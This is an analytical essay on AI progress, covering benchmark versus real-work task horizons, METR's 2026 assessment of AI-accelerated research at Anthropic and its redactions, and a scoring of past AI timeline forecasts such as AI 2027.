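In November 2026, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* estimated that AI's 80% horizon, the length of the tasks it completes with 80% success, was about 16 minutes on OpenAI's own research tasks and nine minutes at Google. Horizons on benchmarks were 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI could complete by a factor of more than 100. Naam also argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, since the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own work rose far more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* had predicted.

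Other evidence supports Naam's point about the gap between benchmarks and real work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November test in which six models attempted tasks that came from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task times on generally skilled people, while a specialist who already knows the work can be up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges. A task that METR rates at four hours might therefore take an OpenAI researcher 24 minutes. If the full tenfold difference applied, the remaining gap at OpenAI would be about 3.3-fold, or roughly six months of progress at METR's latest pace.

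Naam's claim about growth matters more for timelines, and the best reply to it comes from OpenAI's results on longer tasks. Agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. The length of task they could complete 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. Drawing a standard S-shaped curve through each month's two results gives 1.5 to 2.3 doublings, depending on the success rate chosen. METR's pace on benchmarks would give about 1.9. At these lower success rates, progress on real work seems to have been about as fast as progress on benchmarks.

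The 80% horizon could grow much more slowly because many failures on short tasks have little to do with length. Vague instructions or broken tools may cause them, for example. If 15% of tasks fail for such reasons, an agent must complete 94% of the rest to succeed 80% of the time overall. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for unclear or impossible tasks and for faulty tools, and found that this hardly changed the conclusions. But if agents had a 20% chance of failing in every 16 minutes of work, they would complete less than 1% of six-hour tasks. OpenAI's figure for tasks of about that length is 35%, which suggests that many failures on short tasks don't accumulate as tasks get longer.

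This reply also has a weakness, because it relies on the rates that OpenAI says may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. Real progress was slower than the rates imply if researchers have learned which long tasks suit the agents, and faster if they have moved on to harder tasks of the same length.

Unaided task lengths are also a poor measure of how much AI helps researchers now. Mowshowitz quotes METR's finding that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people, and less by working fully autonomously. If an agent does a six-hour task with an hour of human guidance and checking, it hasn't completed the task unaided, but it has saved five hours. Naam's figures are therefore compatible with a large progress multiplier today. They are more useful for estimating when the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive, because it would have to do the whole job without a person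 to correct it.

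## METR's investigation of AI-driven speed-up at Anthropic

Polls and task records can show how much AI helps individual researchers, but only someone with a company's internal data can check whether its research as a whole has sped up. In 2026 Anthropic invited METR to do this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main cause.

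### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and interviewed about 15 key employees. Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of the data it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, staff surveys, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also saw how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had been over time, and which employees the company credited with particular advances.

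This range of data let METR test rival explanations. Benchmark scores can show that a company's models are improving faster, but not whether the cause is more staff, more chips or better use of AI.

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information METR had asked for. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

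Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information before publication. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which findings depended on the redacted information. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers.

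### How much faster the models are improving

The main evidence left in the public version is the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay puts the new rate at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

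The estimate includes models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had disclosed Model 2 in its August risk report and described it as more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

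The newer models in METR's estimate are evidence that the acceleration is lasting. Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it added newer models. Adding them would have lowered the estimate if Claude Mythos Preview had been a single jump and progress had then returned to its old pace.

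The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within METR's chosen method. When METR changed the method, for example by using other benchmarks or leaving out certain models, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Luisa Rodriguez of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours reports that almost every version showed progress going about twice as fast, so the lowest figures seem to come from unusual choices. Overall, METR also judged the speed-up to be about twofold, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

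Toby Ord made the strongest objection that Rodriguez found. He attributes part of the rise to a one-off jump from Mythos's much larger training run, and calculates that progress has been only about 1.4 times as fast after allowing for that jump. This is somewhat below the 1.63 that dprkay got by fitting a jump and a new slope to the same chart.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but this doesn't fully answer Ord. A company's training compute can grow at a steady average rate and still arrive in large steps. Suppose it trains a much bigger model every two years, and one of these models appears a few months after the date an analyst chooses for the break. The slope after that date will be too steep until the record is longer, even though compute is growing no faster in the long run.

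The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR didn't base its conclusion mainly on the AECI scores, which are just the part of its analysis that Anthropic didn't redact. METR has said that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. The economist Karthik Tadepalli, whose simulations gave a 49% chance of a software explosion, tested the finding on public data. He expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced.

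METR's estimate also falls to 1.4 if it includes models from every developer, a different calculation from Ord's. According to Rodriguez, METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic was just catching up, or because it tuned its models to benchmarks less than its rivals did.

Unusually low growth at Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 would also exaggerate the speed-up, and METR lists reasons why growth may have been low in that period. If it was 20% below the company's normal pace, for example, the corrected speed-up would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9. METR's other main worry is that the AECI consists largely of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". Naam thinks such benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice.

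The error could also go the other way, because METR saw signs that the AECI sometimes grows more slowly than AI's effect on the real world. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where benchmark scores aren't rising much faster than before even though AI is now solving Millennium Prize problems. This shows that benchmarks can miss large gains at the top of a field. It doesn't answer Naam's argument, because much of a company's work can't be checked by a computer the way a proof can.

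### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80%, and called this judgement very uncertain. On that estimate, AI alone would not account for a doubled pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI supplied 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72, and other causes supplied 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic would then be progressing at 1.18 times its old pace. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives a progress multiplier of about 1.6, so a year of research with AI achieves as much as about 19 months without it.

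The table repeats this calculation for other speed-ups and other shares.

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Multiplier if AI caused 50% of the increase | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

The multiplier reaches 2 only if the acceleration is near the top of METR's range or AI caused all of it. Most of the combinations give 1.5 or less. But the calculation assumes that AI gave no help before October 2025, and the results are too low if it did. For example, if AI had already raised the old pace by 10%, its contribution today would be 0.81 instead of 0.72, and the multiplier would be about 1.7.

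The 80% figure is for October 2026, and METR thought other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. According to Rodriguez, a burst of hiring, a store of new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but these couldn't explain why it lasted. AI's share must therefore have grown during the year, and it probably averaged less than 80% over the whole year.

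METR's finding on training compute rules out one possible cause of the speed-up other than AI. Kaplan's later account of Anthropic's modest training runs in 2026 fits this finding, though it also comes from the company. Other kinds of spending could still have contributed. For example, a larger supply of chips for experiments would help researchers even if training runs grew no faster than before. METR acknowledges that it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI.

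Rodriguez also points to the timing, since the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. This is weak evidence that AI was the cause. dprkay expects a fairly long delay between a model becoming available and its effects. If better coding agents take several months to improve the next model, they can't explain a change that began in the month they appeared, although they could explain why the faster pace continued.

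Interviews with staff suggest how AI might have had such an effect. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the company was finding very promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. METR heard that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, as in this example, where people still supply the ideas and Claude makes them easier to try. There were also some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

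Staff estimated a far larger effect in informal polls on Slack. In October, employees with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers, and because a gain for one person isn't an equal gain for the company. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

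Estimates of productivity also depend on whether they measure speed or value. In METR's 2026 survey of AI use, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR asked. METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged their own speed in the past.

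In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that we should nevertheless expect an uplift of about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the project or see the redacted evidence. If AI doubles the overall pace of progress while training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to make up the difference. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. If labour and chips for experiments matter equally, speeding up algorithmic research without extra chips requires an uplift equal to the square of the speed-up, so a threefold speed-up takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range therefore gives an uplift of 4 to 9.

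Cotra then accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing to hold progress at its new pace. This raises the estimate to about 10, close to the 12 that staff reported.

The agreement is weaker if we start from a progress multiplier of 1.6. Algorithms would then have to improve only 1.9 to 2.2 times as fast as they would without AI, which requires an uplift of about 4 to 5 before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. By the same method, a true twelvefold uplift would make overall progress 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast. Either the polls are too high or ideas getting harder to find has already cancelled much of the gain, and we can't tell which from the public evidence.

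### No bottleneck in sight

METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute and compute for experiments, and saw no evidence of a significant one that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information.

An absence of bottlenecks means that capabilities can keep improving, but not necessarily faster than they do now. Still, METR thought there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration and, according to Rodriguez, couldn't rule out progress becoming much faster within six months. It also saw evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further.

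If METR is right that AI caused most of the speed-up, its findings count against the most pessimistic view of compute limits. Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate implies that extra researchers add almost nothing without extra chips, in which case AI that mainly makes researchers more productive couldn't have caused most of the speed-up. But Anthropic used more and more computing power during the year, so its experience doesn't show what would happen with a fixed supply of chips, the situation that the argument about a software explosion concerns.

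### What the public can't check

Outsiders can examine the AECI scores and compare the public models with those of other companies, but they can check almost nothing about why progress sped up. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking AI was the main cause, along with many other measures of acceleration. It also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. These parts matter most for predicting takeoff, because the doubled pace could keep rising if AI sustains it, but probably wouldn't if it came from better management or a lucky discovery.

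METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Even the full evidence wouldn't remove all doubt, since METR says much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it into a single picture.

METR's judgement deserves considerable weight because most of those who worked on the project changed their minds after seeing the evidence, though some disagreement remained. The team had thought that a marked acceleration would be surprising, since ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute. However, METR relied on Anthropic for its data and for much of the explanation of what the data meant. The two employees it worked with most closely, who also collected and analysed data for the project, were probably the company's leading experts on measuring the speed-up,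 and METR would have found it hard to notice a mistake that they shared.

In a statement reproduced by AP, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

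That is a reasonable argument for hiding a particular training method, but a less convincing one for hiding broad results, such as the range of METR's estimates for AI's share of the speed-up. A rival would learn very little from that range about how to copy Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of acceleration. Naam complains that Anthropic has released less detailed data on its use of AI than OpenAI has. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation, but supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company and read the full report.

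### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic has a threshold for this kind of acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models become more capable. The company crosses the threshold when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automation by AI rather than faster growth in compute or other resources.

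This wording doesn't require a progress multiplier of 2. Suppose progress reaches twice its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. The multiplier would be about 1.7, but both conditions could still be met because AI is a plausible cause. METR also compared the current pace with the average between March 2024 and October 2025, whereas the policy compares it with the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic had once sustained a pace well above that average, METR's twofold estimate wouldn't be enough to cross the threshold.

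In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below twofold. Benzinga reports that the company was less confident of this than before because its models had become too good for the most concrete tests. Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version that METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below twofold and that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two.

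METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement could therefore have been literally true, but it would also have been true of an acceleration of 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

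Anthropic's position then changed quickly. In the week of METR's report, the company said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. Cotra argued that it had already met it. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic confirmed this in a later filing, based on both the current pace and what it expected from its next models.

Anthropic had planned, by the time it reached the threshold, to make its models much harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development. In the later filing, the company says only that it is evaluating the implications. McCandlish had promised in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood relative to the policy and what new safety and security measures it was taking.

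## Scoring past timeline forecasts

METR's result surprised most of the people who produced it. How much to trust someone's next forecast depends partly on how their earlier ones turned out. Enthusiasts and sceptics both say that events have proved them right, but many of these claims compare a vague statement with whichever event fits it best.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast needs fixed wording, a date and a probability before anyone can score it. "AI will soon transform research" is too vague for any outcome to prove it wrong. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) is a good example of a forecast that can be scored. For each of five fields, including mathematics and video, it names a task that it gives AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one that it gives about a 20% chance.

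The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of five events and four of them happen. The forecasts for those four each score (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and the fifth scores (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, so the average is 0.16. Someone who was certain of all five would score 0 four times and 1 once, for an average of 0.20. Always answering 50% gives 0.25.

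Scores from different questions can't be compared. Someone who gives a 2% chance to each of five things that nobody expects will almost certainly score very well without any special knowledge. A fair comparison uses the same questions, answered at about the same time, because anyone who answers later has seen more evidence.

Many AI forecasts give a range around a number or date. If forecasters give 90% ranges, about nine in ten of those ranges should contain the answer. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) describes asking readers for 90% ranges on how AI would rank in a programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and so scattered that no result could have fallen within more than half of them. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question.

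### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. The language models of 2021 could, with a lot of coaxing, add single-digit numbers correctly more than half the time, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project.

Kokotajlo reviewed his forecasts with the journalist Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had correctly predicted that AI companies would spend over $100 million on training by 2023 and earn it back that year. For 2025, he expected developers to focus less on making models bigger and more on running them for longer in "bureaucracies", groups of models that call on one another and check each other's work. These resemble what companies now call agents. He also expected AI assistants to arrive in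 2026 with no visible effect on economic growth. He underestimated how many people would regularly talk to chatbots by then, guessing hundreds of millions.

He was less accurate about how the rest of the world would respond. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet, with liberals and conservatives using separate technology by 2026. He thought new factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024, but nearly all of them were late and the shortage got worse. American restrictions on selling chips to China came in 2022, two years earlier than he expected. He also thought companies would develop agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research instead.

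Kokotajlo rejects the idea that people with short timelines generally overestimate how fast the physical world will change, and points out that he never predicted robots everywhere. His mistake about factories still matters for takeoff, because the hardware feedback loops depend on how quickly companies can build factories.

*What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)* (2021) has no probabilities for individual events, so we can't give it a Brier score. Kokotajlo wrote in it that he expected reality to diverge quickly from his story. He asked anyone who held this against him to produce their own equally detailed scenario from 2021. That is a fair demand, but such scenarios are rare, so we can't measure how much better he did than other informed people would have.

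Collier asked how far this record should increase our trust in *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". *AI 2027* covers fewer years than the earlier scenario but more technological change. In 2021, Kokotajlo made most of his correct predictions by asking what the obvious next use of existing models would be. *AI 2027* also requires new kinds of learning, new model designs and an intelligence explosion, which are harder to foresee that way.

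### *AI 2027* against events

Newspapers often treated *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, as a confident prediction for 2027. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. The most likely single year, called the mode, can be much earlier if the forecaster also thinks there is a fair chance of a very long wait. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's main events were what the group considered most likely, though one could debate whether that meant the median or the mode. The forecasters at FutureSearch (2025), who contributed to the timeline, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the others did.

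The table compares some of the scenario's predictions with what happened. Most of the results come from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and the group's August update. The revenue figures for September 2026 come from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Subject | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
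| OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals in late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Best Chinese models behind the best American ones in mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
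| China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |

To combine such results, the group estimated how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. For example, the $500 billion valuation came six months after publication instead of two, which is about a third of the predicted pace. In February 2026 the group put overall progress at roughly 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. It averaged over categories of prediction because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and it didn't want one subject to dominate. Averaging over the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%.

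Lifland and Kokotajlo later added a note raising the figure to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%. By then it had stopped counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the large miss on SWE-bench, which may explain some of the improvement. The group publishes its individual grades so others can check them, but it is grading its own predictions.

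Its treatment of time horizons shows how much a score can depend on which version of a forecast is graded. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's 2025 model, which is the better comparison for testing the model. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the graph the group had shown readers, which contained an error. That graph is still the better comparison for testing what the public was told.

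The scenario's takeoff runs through 2027, and these grades cover only the period before it. At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, but this assumes that the pace measured for ordinary progress also applies to an intelligence explosion.

### The dates its authors gave

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past median forecasts for AGI, defined there as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

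| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The AI Futures Project's move to longer timelines at the end of 2025 got a lot of attention. According to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), the group's new model gave May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* presented the later dates as correcting an overly optimistic prediction. The AI Futures Project replied that several newspapers had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a different kind of estimate from the new one, and had attributed the new dates to Kokotajlo when the model was running on Lifland's assumptions. Kokotajlo wrote in a comment on the project's blog that his own estimate for automated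 coding had moved from about 2027 to 2029.

The reasons for the change are more informative about the forecast than the new date is. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares the old and new models using Lifland's central assumptions. The predicted date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031, and the delay of about five years breaks down as follows.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
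|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Updated assumptions, mainly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The old model assumed that AI's help would speed up software progress permanently, as if ideas never got harder to find, and a bug made it exaggerate how much AI would help before the milestone. The group says that fixing these problems changed its views more than any new evidence did. Some blame shortages of electricity, data centres and chips, but slower growth in computing power and staff together explains only about a year of the change.

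A five-year change based on so little new evidence is a good reason to distrust any precise date from this kind of model. The old model gave Lifland December 2028, but he set his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. By December 2025, he thought 2030 had been the better estimate.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This time most of the reasons were empirical. New models had kept to the faster trend in time horizons, and both men now estimated that time horizons double more quickly. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

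*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up coding. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding at the leading companies twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speedup. The coding method tracks the speedup minus one, which would have to rise from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings. If each doubling takes five months, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

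All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. However, he had chosen the inputs to all three himself, and the group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed its views.

By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, with an 80% range from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, with a range from June 2027 to October 2070. Almost any outcome would fit Lifland's range, so nobody could show it to be wrong for many years. Both forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a missed date won't count against the forecasts if governments do. Kokotajlo then gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029. He and his colleagues brought that date forward in November, after METR's report.

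### Tournaments and surveys

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records of predicting world events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which they predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. If that skill carries over to predicting AI progress, their opinion should be given a lot of weight.

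In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 subject experts spent four months forecasting and discussing the same questions about existential and catastrophic risks (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). In July of that year, Lifland wrote that he and the forecasting crowd had badly underestimated progress on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, and MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. He moved his median for AGI from 2060 to about 2050 as a result. The Forecasting Research Institute later set up LEAP, a standing panel whose forecasts from 2025 have begun to come due.

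Surveys of AI researchers have a mixed record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a survey of 352 researchers about six years later, using 32 specific milestones, and judged the group's predicted pace of progress "just right" overall. Planned Obsolescence concluded that most experts were surprised by the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023. By 2023, AI could write high school essays but still couldn't fold laundry or beat people at Angry Birds, so a group's forecasts could be too slow for language, too fast for other skills and right on average. AI research depends mostly on language skills, which makes the average less reassuring.

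The answers also depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey, researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, but 2116 for full automation of every occupation. Employers take time to adopt new technology, which could explain some of the delay, but 69 years is hard to believe and suggests that many respondents hadn't thought much about either date.

Forecasters were much more clearly wrong about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given this a 7% chance by December 2027, for a Brier score of (0.07 − 1)², or 0.86. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

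Some careful models also predicted slower progress than occurred. In 2020, Cotra compared the computing power needed to train AI with estimates for the human brain and got a median of 2050 for AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution. Davidson's later model gave 2040 for AGI. A review by Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that both models were close on how much companies would spend and how much computing each dollar would buy, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. With newer data, Davidson's model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

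That error matters because it compounds. Algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient in five years if they improve by 30% a year, but 243 times as efficient if they improve by 200% a year. The main mistake was in the quantity that the takeoff models are meant to predict.

### Prominent sceptics

Sceptics are harder to score because they rarely give probabilities. According to Todd, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who foresaw how far AI would get in mathematics, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". If Marcus meant a 1% chance, his Brier score would be 0.98, nearly the worst possible. But he didn't state a probability, and one wrong forecast isn't enough to judge anyone's overall accuracy.

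Marcus also called *AI 2027* a work of fiction, according to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*. No one can score that judgement yet, because the events he found least believable are set in 2027 and later. The same article quotes Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, saying around the start of 2026 that many people had lengthened their timelines over the past year as they saw how uneven AI's performance was. The AI Futures Project had also lengthened its timelines, but reversed most of the change within months.

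Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Sceptics were more accurate on this point than anyone who predicted rapid, economy-wide upheaval.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. He started with his March 2025 article, which argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He then looked at the forecasts he and others had made for the LEAP panel, which he joined that August. The table includes FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark.

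| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above each group's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
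| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most 4% | 5.7% |

Todd concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most and AI experts less so, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Three of his own five panel forecasts fell within his stated range, and the other two were far too slow. He thinks his main mistake was placing his estimates halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He corrected this by the end of 2025, and his forecasts were more accurate after that.

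Todd scored forecasts for December 2026 in October, which exaggerates the general pattern of underestimation. Events can prove a forecast too low before its deadline, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline arrives. For example, Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue from frontier AI by the end of the year was still open when he wrote, and it may turn out to be too high. The misses in mathematics and coding, however, are too large to be explained by early scoring.

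The questions also overlap. If AI stays on the faster trend, scores in mathematics and coding, time horizons and revenue will all tend to beat forecasts that assumed the slower trend. A person who bet on the faster trend would then be right on every row of the table because of one correct judgment. Todd also gives no single score for each group, so we know their ranking better than the gaps between them.

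Forecasts in a separate survey for 2025 were much more accurate, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of that year was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Respondents were too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (60% against 72.6%), and on the hacking benchmark Cybench, by 20 percentage points. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% against 81%). Even these well-informed respondents were most wrong about revenue, predicting only about half the actual total for the leading companies. The failure to foresee fast progress was therefore common but not universal.

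### Which forecasters people remember

Kokotajlo told Collier that over the past decade "the sensible moderates keep getting wrecked". He accepts that some people were too bullish, including a few at OpenAI and Anthropic who expected AGI by now, but calls them a clear minority. That may be true of the people he knows. Testing the claim more widely would require collecting bold forecasts before their outcomes were known, because failed ones are easy to forget.

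*2025 in AI predictions* records some forecasts that failed. One person predicted that AI would score 75% on the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark by the end of 2025, but the best score was 37.2%. Another expected a small, continuously learning model to match GPT-4 within six months, which didn't happen. Either prediction might have received more attention if it had been right.

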